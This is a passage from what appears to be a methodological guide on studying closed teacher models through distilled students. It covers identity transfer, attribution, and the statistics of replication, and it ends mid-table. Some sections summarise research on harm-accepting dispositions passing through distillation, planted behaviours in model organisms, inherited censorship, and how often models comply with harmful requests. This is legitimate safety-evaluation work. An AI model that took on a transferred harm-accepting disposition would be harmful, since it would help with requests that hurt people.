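Experiments from 2026 on how models identify themselves test more directly whether a student that learns its teacher's style also picks up other traits. The researchers collected answers to everyday questions from several closed models and removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company. They fine-tuned open models on 1,000 answers from each teacher, then asked each student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

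One of the open models was OLMo-3-32B, in a version not yet trained to follow instructions. It called itself Claude in 52.8% of samples after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4 and in 54.0% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 5, but in only 2.8% after the same training on answers written by people. OLMo called itself GPT in 25.6% of samples before any fine-tuning, 45.5% after training on human answers and 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's, so about 44% of the total rise would have happened without GPT-4o's answers. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on OLMo.

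The likely explanation is that OLMo's data for pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, already included a lot of text by and about AI models. Some of that text was written by Claude and gave Claude's name. Fine-tuning taught OLMo to write in the same style, and OLMo then produced the name associated with that style. Two observations support this. Models whose pre-training text was older, and so contained less AI writing, generally showed a weaker effect. Students also tended to name an older and more widely discussed model than their teacher. For example, one student of Claude Sonnet 4 identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

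To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in caveman English ("Brazil have many cities") and remove the formatting. They used the rewritten answers to train the three instruction-tuned models that had shown the largest effects. In two of them, the effect almost disappeared. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so the content of the answers must also have contributed there.

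The researchers then tested whether a student that called itself Claude also expressed Claude's opinions. They used a large Qwen model, which called itself Claude in 40.3% of samples after training on Claude's answers and in 4.0% after training on human answers. They asked the student 20 questions about politically sensitive Chinese topics, five times each. It asserted the Chinese government's position significantly more often than Claude, which almost never did. In all five answers about Taiwan, the student called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude hedged every time.

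The researchers call the work exploratory. They trained each student once, with a single random seed, used only 22 identity questions and did not tune the training settings, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The gap between 2.8% and 52.8% is unlikely to be noise, though another training run could change its size somewhat. The test of opinions is also limited because 1,000 everyday questions probably gave the student little chance to learn Claude's views on China. A student trained on Claude's answers about Taiwan might well have adopted them. Still, the experiment shows that a student can take on its teacher's style, and even its name, without adopting views that the training data hardly touched.

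### Style without behaviour, and behaviour without style

Later training may also separate style from behaviour. R1's grammar was still recognisable in its students' descendants after reinforcement learning. In Tang and Yen's experiments, preference training moved a student's harm-avoidance rate far from its teacher's. A released student could therefore still write like its teacher after its behaviour has changed, although neither team measured both style and behaviour in the same model.

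A student can also behave like its teacher without writing like it. A student trained on 10,000 prompts, each paired only with the teacher's one-word decision to "answer" or "refuse", might learn to make those decisions much as its teacher does while its longer answers still read like its starting model's. An attribution method would find little trace of the teacher in those answers, but the student could be an excellent proxy for the teacher in a study of refusals.

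In Tang and Yen's work on imprinting, a less extreme example, a disposition to accept or avoid harm passed to students through correct science answers that another model had rewritten. They did not try to attribute the students to their teachers, so some of the teacher's style may have survived the rewriting, as it did when Sun and colleagues had a model paraphrase text. But the study's two main teachers were versions of the same Qwen model. They usually preferred the same words yet differed widely in harm avoidance, so an attribution method that confuses closely related models could easily credit a student to a teacher with the opposite disposition.

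### Using attribution in a study of a proxy

A successful attribution is evidence of shared behaviour only if it is more likely when the behaviour is shared than when it isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a method identifies the right teacher for 95 of every 100 students that share their teacher's refusal habits, and for 90 of every 100 that don't. A researcher who is initially 50% confident that a student shares those habits should be only 51% confident after a successful attribution, and 33% confident after a failed one. The better a method is at identifying the teacher of every student, the less a researcher can learn from a successful attribution about any particular behaviour.

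A failed attribution is more informative than a successful one, so attribution is a useful early check for researchers who train their own student. If a method can't identify the teacher from the student's text, training may have been too short or used the wrong data, and it is worth finding out before paying for a large comparison with the teacher. The starting model should take the same test, since a method that already attributes its text to the teacher can't show that distillation worked. Jang and colleagues did not test SCOUT on failed distillations. They kept only students that had improved on standard benchmarks, which excluded 5 of the 24 in each of their two main groups.

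For a downloaded student, attribution can support its makers' account of which model taught it, or suggest that a later teacher has replaced the first. Jang and colleagues warn against treating the result as conclusive and recommend checking it against independent evidence of the model's history. Even if the lineage were certain, it would show only that the student had the opportunity to learn the behaviour.

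Researchers with several students of the same teacher can test whether attribution predicts the behaviour they care about. They can compare how strongly SCOUT assigns each student to the teacher with how often that student agrees with the teacher on, for example, medical refusals. If the two rise together across students with different starting models and amounts of training, the attribution score is useful evidence about refusals in similar students. There is some reason for caution, because in Yang and colleagues' comparison of agents, similarity to Claude in messages correlated only moderately with similarity in tool use.

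## How is a study's key result repeated on the teacher by sampling?

To replicate a finding on the teacher, researchers rerun the comparison that produced the student's result with fresh samples from both models and check whether the teacher's responses change in the same way as the student's.

In an invented example, researchers ask a student questions that contain a false claim, and it accepts the claim in 10% of its answers. When they add the sentence "I have already told my colleagues this" to the prompt, the rate rises to 25%. They want to know whether the closed teacher reacts the same way.

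### Choosing the comparison

A study may report dozens of results, and most budgets won't cover enough teacher samples to repeat them all. The result to repeat is the one that would force the researchers to withdraw their conclusion if it didn't hold on the teacher. In the example, that is the rise from 10% to 25%.

The comparison must also be visible in the teacher's text. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reports that writing out the reasoning improves the answers, that some attention heads follow the reasoning, and that small changes to the activations during reasoning can flip the final answer. With a closed teacher, sampling could test only the first claim, and only if the API let users switch the reasoning off.

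The next step is to write the result as a formula. For each question q, let p₀(q) be the probability that the model accepts the claim without the added sentence, and p₁(q) the probability with it. The effect is

Δ = average over questions of [p₁(q) − p₀(q)]

and for the student it is 15 percentage points. The same rise is also a ratio of 2.5 and a tripling of the odds (from 1:9 to 1:3). These scales can disagree about what an equally large effect would be in the teacher. If the teacher accepts only 2% of the claims to begin with, the matching rate with the added sentence would be 17% on the first scale, 5% on the second and 5.8% on the third. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the teacher's data, or they could later pick whichever one makes the match look best.

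### Why a contrast is a better target than a rate

Many errors affect both conditions about equally, so they largely cancel when researchers subtract one rate from the other. Suppose a judge wrongly reports acceptance in a share f of the answers that reject the claim, and misses a share m of the answers that accept it. Then

judged rate = f + (1 − f − m) × true rate

Suppose also that both models really go from 10% to 25% and that m is 10% for both, but that f is 5% on the student's text and 15% on the teacher's.

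| | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate, both models | 10.0% | 25.0% | 15.0 points |
| Judged rate, student | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 points |
| Judged rate, teacher | 22.5% | 33.8% | 11.3 points |

Without the sentence, the judge makes two identical models look nine points apart, but the measured effects of adding the sentence differ by only 1.5 points, because much of the judge's error cancels when the two conditions are compared. Similarly, a hidden system prompt that makes the teacher more cautious in both conditions would distort the difference between them less than it distorts the result in either one.

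The judge's errors don't cancel if the added sentence changes them. A judge that reads "I have already told my colleagues this" may be more likely to conclude that the model gave in, so researchers should remove the sentence before judging. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter setup in which each model has two judges from other companies, and neither judge is told the model's identity or the experimental condition.

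A contrast between two conditions can miss an effect when both rates are near 0% or 100%. For example, if the teacher accepts no claims in either condition, the questions may have been too easy for it, and harder ones might still reveal the effect.

### Fixing the plan before the first teacher call

API calls cost so little that researchers can easily keep changing the wording until the teacher gives the result they expected. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated studies of anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number has on an estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing the right combination.

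Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. For a replication on a teacher, the plan should contain:

- the questions and the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt
- the exact versions of both models, with their sampling settings and length limits
- the judge, its instructions, and a rule for cases where judges disagree
- the treatment of refusals, empty answers and answers that break off
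- the formula for the effect and a rule for deciding the outcome
- the number of wordings and models that the researchers tried beforehand.

Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low price is the reason to preregister, because researchers can afford to run many versions and report only one. The temptation is especially strong in a replication, since researchers know from the student's result which number to hope for. They could still search first and register afterwards, so Vaccaro's template includes a history of earlier trials. The template also lets researchers make changes after a pilot, such as switching to harder questions, if they specify in the plan what would trigger those changes.

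*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before any data was collected, and its software stopped if the API returned an unexpected model identifier. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) also named the graphics card and driver. It allowed one change to them before the first replication call, and any later change would end the run. Specifying the hardware suits the student, which runs on the researchers' own machines.

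A pilot is worthwhile even with the default sampling settings. In the door-in-the-face study, the researchers sent no sampling settings, so that every model ran as it does for ordinary users. Across repeated runs of the same test, 23.3% of the pairs of final replies from GPT-5.6 Sol were identical character for character, compared with less than 0.7% for most of the other models. Repeated samples from a teacher like GPT-5.6 Sol therefore provide less information than the same number from a more varied student.

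### New questions for both models

A replication, like a test of agreement, needs new questions for both models, because results often shrink on a second test. Vaccaro cites a large replication project in psychology in which 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and the replicated effects were about half as large as the originals. If the student's rise shrinks to 8 points on new questions, that is the figure to compare with the teacher's rise, and a teacher that also rises 8 points is no evidence against the proxy.

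Questions used to select the student are also unsuitable. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers chose the point in each student's training at which it showed a planted behaviour about as often as its teacher. This made the two rates close by design on those questions, so they also reported the students' rates on a separate test set.

Repeating a study on another model filters out many, but not all, false results caused by a prompt's wording. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) used two tasks in which the true effect was zero. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were publicly available, were written by AI. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not recur on the next model released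 in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other.

More than a quarter of these false effects carried over to the next model. A student and its teacher may share such errors more often, because the student learned from the teacher's text. An effect that appears in both can still be an artefact of the prompt or the judge.

### Running the controls alongside

Each question should go to the student, the teacher and the starting model, with and without the added sentence. The calls should run in random order over the same period, so that a change in the API can't affect one condition more than the other. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) found little change over a short interval in its teacher, DeepSeek's chat model, although the API offered no fixed version. The researchers queried the teacher again on the same inputs as its student. When they repeated 128 of those inputs four days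 later, the teacher's agreement with its earlier choices moved by less than 0.4 percentage points. A longer study can't assume the same stability.

If the starting model already goes from 10% to 25% before distillation, the student's effect did not come from the teacher. If the teacher shows the effect too, the finding is true of the teacher because the researchers measured it there. But this match gives them no reason to trust the student on other findings, since the starting model would have predicted the teacher's result equally well.

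*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning of three models: DeepSeek-R1, a student distilled from it, and the student's starting model, Qwen2.5-14B. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the student's way of dividing a problem into steps had a similarity of 0.728 to R1's, where 1 means identical structure. The starting model already scored 0.715, so almost all of this similarity existed before distillation. Distillation had more effect on how the model moved between calculating, checking and backtracking, where similarity to R1 rose from 0.771 to 0.878.

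A positive control is an effect that researchers already know to exist in the teacher. They measure it with the same API settings, judge and analysis as the finding. If it doesn't appear, the set-up is too insensitive or contains a mistake, and a failure to find the new effect means little. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) describes a suitable kind of effect. When multiple-choice questions included a cue, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, models sometimes switched to D. The control should be about as strong as the effect under study, because even a poor set-up would detect a much stronger one, such as the effect of telling the teacher to accept every claim. Researchers also need evidence of the known effect in the same version of the teacher, either from earlier work or from a pilot.

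To guard against the opposite error, researchers add a placebo, an irrelevant sentence of similar length such as "I am writing this from my office". If acceptance rises just as much, the mention of colleagues isn't the cause. Tang and Yen applied the same idea to training. Besides their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, they trained a version of Qwen3-32B on material in the same format but unrelated to safety. It took the safer option in 48.6% of scenarios, against 50.6% for the unmodified model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The training format was therefore unlikely to explain the large shift in the harm-accepting teacher.

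### Judge errors, refusals and empty answers

Human labels for a random sample of each model's answers in each condition give f and m, and the corrected rate is

(judged rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

For the teacher in the table above, this gives (22.5 − 15) / 0.75, which is the true rate of 10%. If researchers had validated the judge only on the student's text and used those error rates for the teacher, they would have got (22.5 − 5) / 0.85, or 20.6%, about twice the true rate.

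Refusals can reverse a result. Suppose the teacher gives 1,000 responses in each condition. Without the added sentence, it never refuses and accepts the claim 100 times. With the sentence, it refuses 400 times and accepts the claim in 90 of the other 600. Acceptance then falls from 10% to 9% of all responses but rises from 10% to 15% of the responses that aren't refusals.

Both figures are correct, but the share of all responses is usually the better main measure because it covers the same questions in both conditions. Leaving out refusals removes some questions from one condition only, and those may be the ones where the teacher would have behaved differently. The refusal rate belongs beside the main result, since a sentence that makes the teacher refuse 40% of the time has clearly had an effect.

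An empty answer may come from the model, a filter, a technical error or a length limit reached while the model was reasoning, so coding it as a refusal is a guess. In an example rule from the template by Thomas and colleagues, researchers repeat the request once with identical settings and, if that fails, drop the answer or fill in a value by a stated method. Researchers using the template also state the rate of invalid answers above which they will abandon the model. If some answers are still missing, researchers can calculate the effect under the most and least favourable assumptions about them to see whether the conclusion depends on how they are coded.

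### Five possible outcomes

Before sampling, the researchers in the example set two thresholds. An effect below 5 points would be too small to support their finding, and an effect within 5 points of the student's would count as the same size. The student again shows a rise of 15 points on the new questions. The researchers compute a 95% interval for the teacher's effect. This is a range of values compatible with the samples, and it narrows as the number of samples grows.

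| Outcome | Teacher's rates | Effect in points (interval) | What the researchers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction and size | 8% to 23% | +15 (11 to 19) | The sentence affects the teacher about as much as the student on questions of this kind |
| Same direction but smaller | 4% to 11% | +7 (5 to 9) | The sentence affects the teacher, but the student overstates by how much |
| No detectable effect | 10% to 11% | +1 (−2 to 4) | Any effect on the teacher is too small to support the finding |
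| Reversed effect | 12% to 6% | −6 (−9 to −3) | The student is misleading about this effect |
| Inconclusive | 9% to 15% | +6 (−4 to 16) | Nothing yet about whether the finding holds |

If the effect has the same direction and size in the teacher as in the distilled model, the researchers can state the finding for the teacher and report the teacher's figures. They can't say that the same mechanism produces the effect in both models, or that a differently worded sentence would also produce it.

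A smaller effect on the teacher supports a claim about direction but not the student's figure of 15 points. Here, whether the results match depends on the scale. The teacher's rise from 4% to 11% roughly triples the odds, as does the student's rise from 10% to 25%, so researchers who had registered the odds ratio as their measure would count the results as a match.

An ordinary significance test would label both "no detectable effect" and "inconclusive" as not significant, but they call for different responses. In the first case the interval excludes any effect of 5 points or more, so the finding has failed on the teacher, provided that the positive control worked. In the second the interval includes both zero and the student's 15 points, and only more samples can settle the matter. (An interval from 6 to 14 would fall between two rows of the table. It establishes the direction but leaves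 open whether the effect is smaller than the student's.)

If the effect is reversed on the teacher, researchers should check the refusals and the judge before interpreting it. If the reversal remains after those checks, they shouldn't use the student in place of the teacher in further work on this kind of prompt.

### A pattern repeated on five closed models

In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) repeated a result from open models on closed ones. The study measured how often models help with harmful requests in seven domains, with 20 scenarios in each. Each scenario had two versions, one asking the model to analyse a harm and the other asking for help in committing it. Five open models answered each version three times, giving 4,200 responses. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, scored the responses. The compliance rate is the share of requests for help that received substantive harmful guidance.

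Bugaud then ran the same scenarios on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and three Claude models. The study did not distill any of the open models from these closed ones, so this was not a test of distilled proxies. One open model, the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, was presumably distilled from R1, but Bugaud did not test R1 itself. He reached the closed models through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, which adds its own instructions and filters. The table shows compliance rates.

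| Domain | Open models, average | Closed models, average | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Highest of the Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 9.4% | 35.0% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Science fraud | 69.7% | 16.4% | 35.0% | 40.4% | 5.0% |
| Labour | 49.7% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.7% | 0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
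| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Surveillance and science fraud had the highest average compliance in both groups, though in opposite order. The pattern had the same direction but was much smaller in the closed models. The open models' rates could therefore have been used to identify the two domains where the closed models complied most, but they would have been a very poor estimate of the closed models' rates.

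Bugaud's description of the closed models' pattern as identical in shape is too strong, because the pattern is clear only in GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2 complied more often on environmental crime than on surveillance, but the interval for its environmental crime rate runs from 0% to 44.4%. The Claude models complied so rarely that their rates are little evidence for or against any ordering of the categories.

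The way Bugaud handled missing answers may also have strengthened the pattern. The product returned nothing after three retries for 22 prompts, all about environmental crime or trafficking, and Bugaud counted these as refusals. The open models had low compliance in both domains, so this choice pushed the closed models' results in the expected direction. Filters also blocked many GPT-5.2 prompts, leaving as few as 4 of the 20 scenarios in some domains.

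The judge is another weakness. Bugaud had a second model check 140 responses, and the two judges agreed on compliance 94.9% of the time. But he reports this check only for text from open models, and no humans checked the labels. The closed models' average compliance was 4.7%, so even if the judge wrongly marked only 5% of their non-compliant responses as compliant, those errors could account for most of it.

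Bugaud argues that the product's extra safeguards make the test conservative, because the models without them would comply at least as often. That is plausible for the overall compliance rate, but a filter may block some topics more than others, which would distort the comparison between domains. His ethics statement also describes all the experiments as local runs of open models, which contradicts the closed-model part of the study. He has kept the prompts and responses private because they could be misused, so outsiders would have to rebuild the study to check it.

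### Evidence from students and their own teachers

No published study appears to have repeated a finding from a student model on that student's closed teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* comes closest, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher, but it compares general habits of tool use rather than repeating an experimental result. It also relies on existing records, 284 from Claude and 498 from the student, so many of the student's runs have no counterpart from Claude.

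Researchers have at least run open teachers and their students on the same problems. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reports that models trained on data from DeepSeek-R1 did far better on simple reasoning problems than their starting models, and that the larger ones matched or outperformed R1. This result compares accuracy, so it doesn't show whether changing the prompt affects R1 and its students in the same way.

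*R1dacted* (2025) worked in the opposite direction, from teacher to student. It collected 10,030 prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics that R1 censored, either by refusing or by giving a stock answer favourable to China. R1's six official students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, so anyone who tested only the students would have concluded that R1 hardly censors at all. Choosing prompts that R1 censored exaggerates the gap, but in 66 of 96 topic categories R1 also censored all 30 newly written questions, so selection can't explain much of it.

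The students were large enough to learn R1's censorship. When the team added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 distillation examples, a student with 7 billion parameters censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. A few dozen API calls on sensitive topics would have exposed the difference between R1 and its official students, without access to R1's weights.

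## How many teacher samples does a replication need?

In the invented study from the last section, the sentence "I have already told my colleagues this" raises the student's acceptance of false claims from 10% to 25%. The researchers can sample the student almost without limit, so the number of teacher samples limits what they can learn from the replication. They have to choose that number before they know how large the effect is in the teacher.

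### Comparing two rates

Suppose the teacher's true rates are p₀ without the sentence and p₁ with it, and that researchers collect n independent responses in each condition. If they repeated the whole study many times, the measured rise would vary from one study to the next. Its typical spread, the standard error, is

SE = √{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n}

A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen in 5% of studies if the sentence had no effect. Power is the chance of a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true rise δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Solving δ = 2.80 SE for n gives

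n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / δ²

To detect a difference between 10% and 25%, the study needs 7.85 × 0.2775 / 0.0225, or about 97 responses per condition. If the teacher's effect is half as large, a rise from 10% to 17.5%, it needs about 327 per condition. For a rise of 5 points, the smallest that would support the researchers' finding, it needs about 683.

### Why the student's effect is a poor basis for planning

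Replications are often too small because researchers choose a sample size that would detect the effect as originally reported, as Simonsohn (2013) explains in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*. Reported effects tend to be too large because journals mostly publish significant results, and a study is more likely to get one when chance has exaggerated the effect.

This bias can be strong. With the numbers above, 97 responses per condition and a true rise of 7.5 points, a study has only 33% power. Its result is significant only if it measures a rise of nearly 10 points or more, so the significant studies report a rise of about 13 points on average. In Simonsohn's example, with 20 people per group, the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations and the published studies average 0.78. He calculates that if original studies have 50% power, replications reported to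 have 80% power actually have 51%.

Selection within a single study has the same effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changed other behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, self-interest shifted by about 18 points. He chose it for the main study, wrote new questions, and found a shift of 12 points. The preliminary interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, so the two results are compatible, but a replication planned around 18 points would have used too few samples.

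First running the student on the replication's new questions removes this bias, but the teacher's effect may still be smaller than the student's. It is safer to choose a sample size that can detect the smallest effect that would matter or, if that is too expensive, to state which effects the study will probably miss.

### When has a replication failed?

A small replication can miss a real effect, so a non-significant result isn't enough to show that a finding failed to replicate. *Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) counts a replication as failed if its 90% confidence interval lies wholly below the effect size that the original study had 33% power to detect. Such a result rules out any effect that the original study could reasonably have detected.

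Suppose the student study used 100 responses per condition. If the starting rate was 10%, the study had 33% power to detect a rise of about 7.4 points. Suppose the teacher then accepts 10% of claims without the sentence and 12% with it. With 250 responses per condition, the 90% interval for the increase runs from about −2.6 to 6.6 points. This excludes 7.4, so the replication has failed. With 50 per condition, the interval runs from −8.3 to 12.3 points, which includes both 0 and 7.4, so the result is inconclusive. Simonsohn recommends 2.5 times the original sample, which gives about 80% power to conclude that the replication failed if the true effect is zero.

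The rule suits a published study with a modest sample, but it works poorly when the student study is very large. With 10,000 student responses per condition, the benchmark falls to about 0.65 points and the rule requires 25,000 teacher responses per condition. In his textbook chapter *Replication Studies*, Lakens reports the criticism that 33% is arbitrary, and prefers a test against the smallest effect that would matter.

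Lakens considers a direct test of whether two effects differ the most intuitive approach, but it usually has low power because nobody can enlarge the original study. Researchers with a student model can collect more responses from it until they know its 15-point rise precisely, which leaves only the teacher's sampling error. A true teacher effect of 7.5 points is equally far from zero and 15, so about 327 teacher responses per condition give 80% power to detect the effect and the same power to show that it is smaller than the student's.

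### More prompts or more samples per prompt

All these figures assume independent responses. Ten responses to one prompt are not independent, because a claim that fools the teacher once will probably fool it again. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this. It is 0 if the teacher has the same acceptance rate on every prompt, and 1 if it always does the same thing on a given prompt. With m prompts and k samples per prompt, the variance of a single measured rate is

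[p(1 − p) / mk] × [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

With ten samples per prompt and an ICC of 0.3, the last factor is 3.7, so 1,000 responses to 100 prompts give about as much information as 270 independent ones. More samples from the same prompts could never raise that number above 333, because each prompt contributes the equivalent of at most 1/ICC independent responses. To estimate a single rate, it is therefore always better to use a call on a new prompt than on another sample from an old one.

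A reworded question still counts as the same question. Kaplan used six paraphrases of most of his questions, and calculated his intervals by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of single responses. Ignoring such groups can make a study look far more precise than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard errors for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

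Having the judge rate the same response again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports intraclass correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 when language models rated the same item repeatedly, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In Kaplan's study, the classifier that labelled the responses accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in each comparison, so more questions would have improved precision much more than a better classifier.

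Miller advises against setting the teacher's temperature to zero to avoid repeated sampling, because doing so changes the quantity under study. At temperature zero, the teacher always takes the most probable token. Suppose it answers with a single word, and the added sentence raises its chance of accepting a claim from 10% to 25% on every question. At temperature zero, it would reject every claim with or without the added sentence, and the effect would disappear.

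### The same prompts in both conditions

Some false claims are more convincing than others. If each condition has its own questions, one may get more of the convincing ones by chance. When both conditions use the same questions, a convincing claim raises acceptance in both, and most of that variation disappears when researchers subtract one rate from the other. Miller derives the sample size for comparing two models this way, and the same formula works for one model under two prompts:

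m = 7.85 × [ω² + (σ₀² + σ₁²) / k] / δ²

Here m is the number of questions and k is the number of samples per question in each condition. ω² is the variance of the true effect across questions, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the average variances of repeated responses to the same question, without and with the sentence. Differences between questions that affect both conditions equally don't appear in the formula.

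The table gives the total number of teacher calls needed to detect the rise from 10% to 25%. The calculation uses two invented values, an ICC of 0.3 in each condition and a correlation of 0.8 between a question's two rates.

| Samples per question and condition | Different questions in each condition | Same questions in both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 calls | 150 calls |
| 2 | 252 | 165 |
| 5 | 426 | 208 |
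| 10 | 716 | 281 |

Asking both models the same questions saves about a fifth of the calls with one sample per question, and more than half with ten. Reaching a given precision still takes more calls with repeated samples than with new questions, but the difference is much smaller than when estimating a single rate. Repeated samples are mainly useful when suitable questions are scarce. In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions, and going from one to ten samples per question lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using the same number of calls on 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2.

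*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives the difference in accuracy needed for significance on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Two models with accuracies near 50% have to differ by about 11 points. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated samples as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared pairs of models, not pairs of prompts, so the reductions in a replication could be larger or smaller.

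The design in the last row of the table also needs only about 14 questions, which is too few to represent false claims in general. The normal approximation behind the formula is also unreliable at that size. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a position paper against using such approximations below a few hundred data points. Researchers can check a small design by simulating a thousand studies with the planned number of questions, using variances estimated from the student, and counting how many detect the effect. To analyze the real data, they can use the Python library described in *evalci* (2026), which supports comparisons with paired questions and repeated samples.

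### Rare behaviours

If a behaviour never appears in the teacher's responses, the researchers can only set an upper limit on its rate. A behaviour with rate p is absent from n independent responses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. With no cases in 300 responses, the limit is about 1%.

If the behaviour doesn't appear in 300 teacher samples, researchers can rule out that the teacher shares a student's rate of 2%, but not that it shows the behaviour much more rarely. A teacher that shows the behaviour in one of every 1,000 responses on average has about a 74% chance of not showing it in 300 samples. Researchers would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

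Sampling the same prompts repeatedly raises the limit. If the 300 responses are ten samples on each of 30 prompts, the limit is about 3.7% with an ICC of 0.3, and 9.5% if the teacher always does the same thing on a given prompt. The ICC can't be estimated from these data because the outcome is the same in every response. Taking one sample on each of 300 prompts avoids the problem.

A judge that misses a fifth of real cases raises the 1% upper limit to 1.25%. False alarms are easier to deal with, since a person can read the few responses that the judge marks as positive. Measuring a *change* in a rare behaviour takes far more responses than setting an upper limit on its rate. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 independent responses per condition.

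### Showing that two rates are close

Because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two rates are similar, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. (The interval is 90% because the claim combines two tests at the 5% level, one at each end of the margin.)

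Suppose the student's rate is known precisely and the teacher's true rate is the same 10%. For an 80% chance of passing both tests, each may fail only 10% of the time, so the required number of teacher responses is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × p(1 − p) / margin²

which is 8.56 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 310 independent responses. If the teacher's true rate were 12%, only 3 points of the margin would be left and the test would need about 725.

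Showing that the teacher's effect is close in size to the student's takes about ten times as many calls as showing that the effect exists. If the teacher's true rise equals the student's 15 points, then under the assumptions in the table, researchers need about 740 questions, each asked in both conditions, to show that the two rises are within 5 points of each other. That comes to 1,480 calls.

If researchers haven't agreed on a margin, they can report the smallest one their data would support. Kaplan calls this an equivalence bound and reports it whenever a comparison shows no shift, so readers can judge whether a change of that size would matter to them.

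### Stopping early without inflating errors

Checking the results along the way and stopping once they are significant saves money on calls, but it raises the false positive rate of an ordinary test. If the sentence has no effect and researchers test at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, they will find a significant effect at some point in about 14% of studies. With 20 equally spaced checks, the figure is about 25%. Adding samples only when the first result is disappointing inflates errors in the same way.

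A group-sequential test allows a fixed number of checks and makes each one stricter, so that the total false-positive rate stays at 5%. With two equally spaced checks, Pocock's method tests at about the 2.9% level each time, while the O'Brien–Fleming method tests at about 0.5% halfway through and 4.8% at the end. The O'Brien–Fleming method rarely stops early unless the effect is very large, but its maximum sample is barely larger than that of a test with no early check. Pocock's method stops early more often, but for the same power its maximum sample is about 11% larger than with no early check.

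E-values let researchers check the evidence after every response. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the product of independent e-values is also an e-value. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to guarantee that, if there is no effect, the running product has at most a 1/c chance of *ever* reaching c.

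In the example, researchers can build such a product by starting at 1 and asking the teacher each question once with the sentence and once without. If the teacher accepts the claim only with the sentence, they multiply the product by 1.5. If it accepts only without the sentence, they multiply by 0.5, and if both responses are the same, they leave the product unchanged. Without a real effect, increases and decreases are equally likely, so the product doesn't grow on average. A second product with the factors swapped tests for an effect in the other direction. If researchers stop when either product reaches 40, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. Thirteen increases and two decreases, in any order, bring the first product to 1.5¹³ × 0.5², or about 49.

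With the rates and correlation assumed in the table, this test takes roughly 80 questions on average, compared with 75 for the fixed test at 80% power. But an unlucky run can take many more, so the method suits researchers who can extend their budget. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) recommends this kind of test because API studies often end early when budgets run out or models are retired. The test also requires independent questions. For dependent samples, the paper advises combining them into blocks and betting once per block. Researchers who take several samples per question should therefore treat each question as one block.

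### A plan for 600 teacher calls

Suppose the researchers can afford 600 teacher calls. The student and the starting model answer the same prompts on local hardware, so their responses don't count towards the 600.

| Use | Teacher calls |
|---|---|
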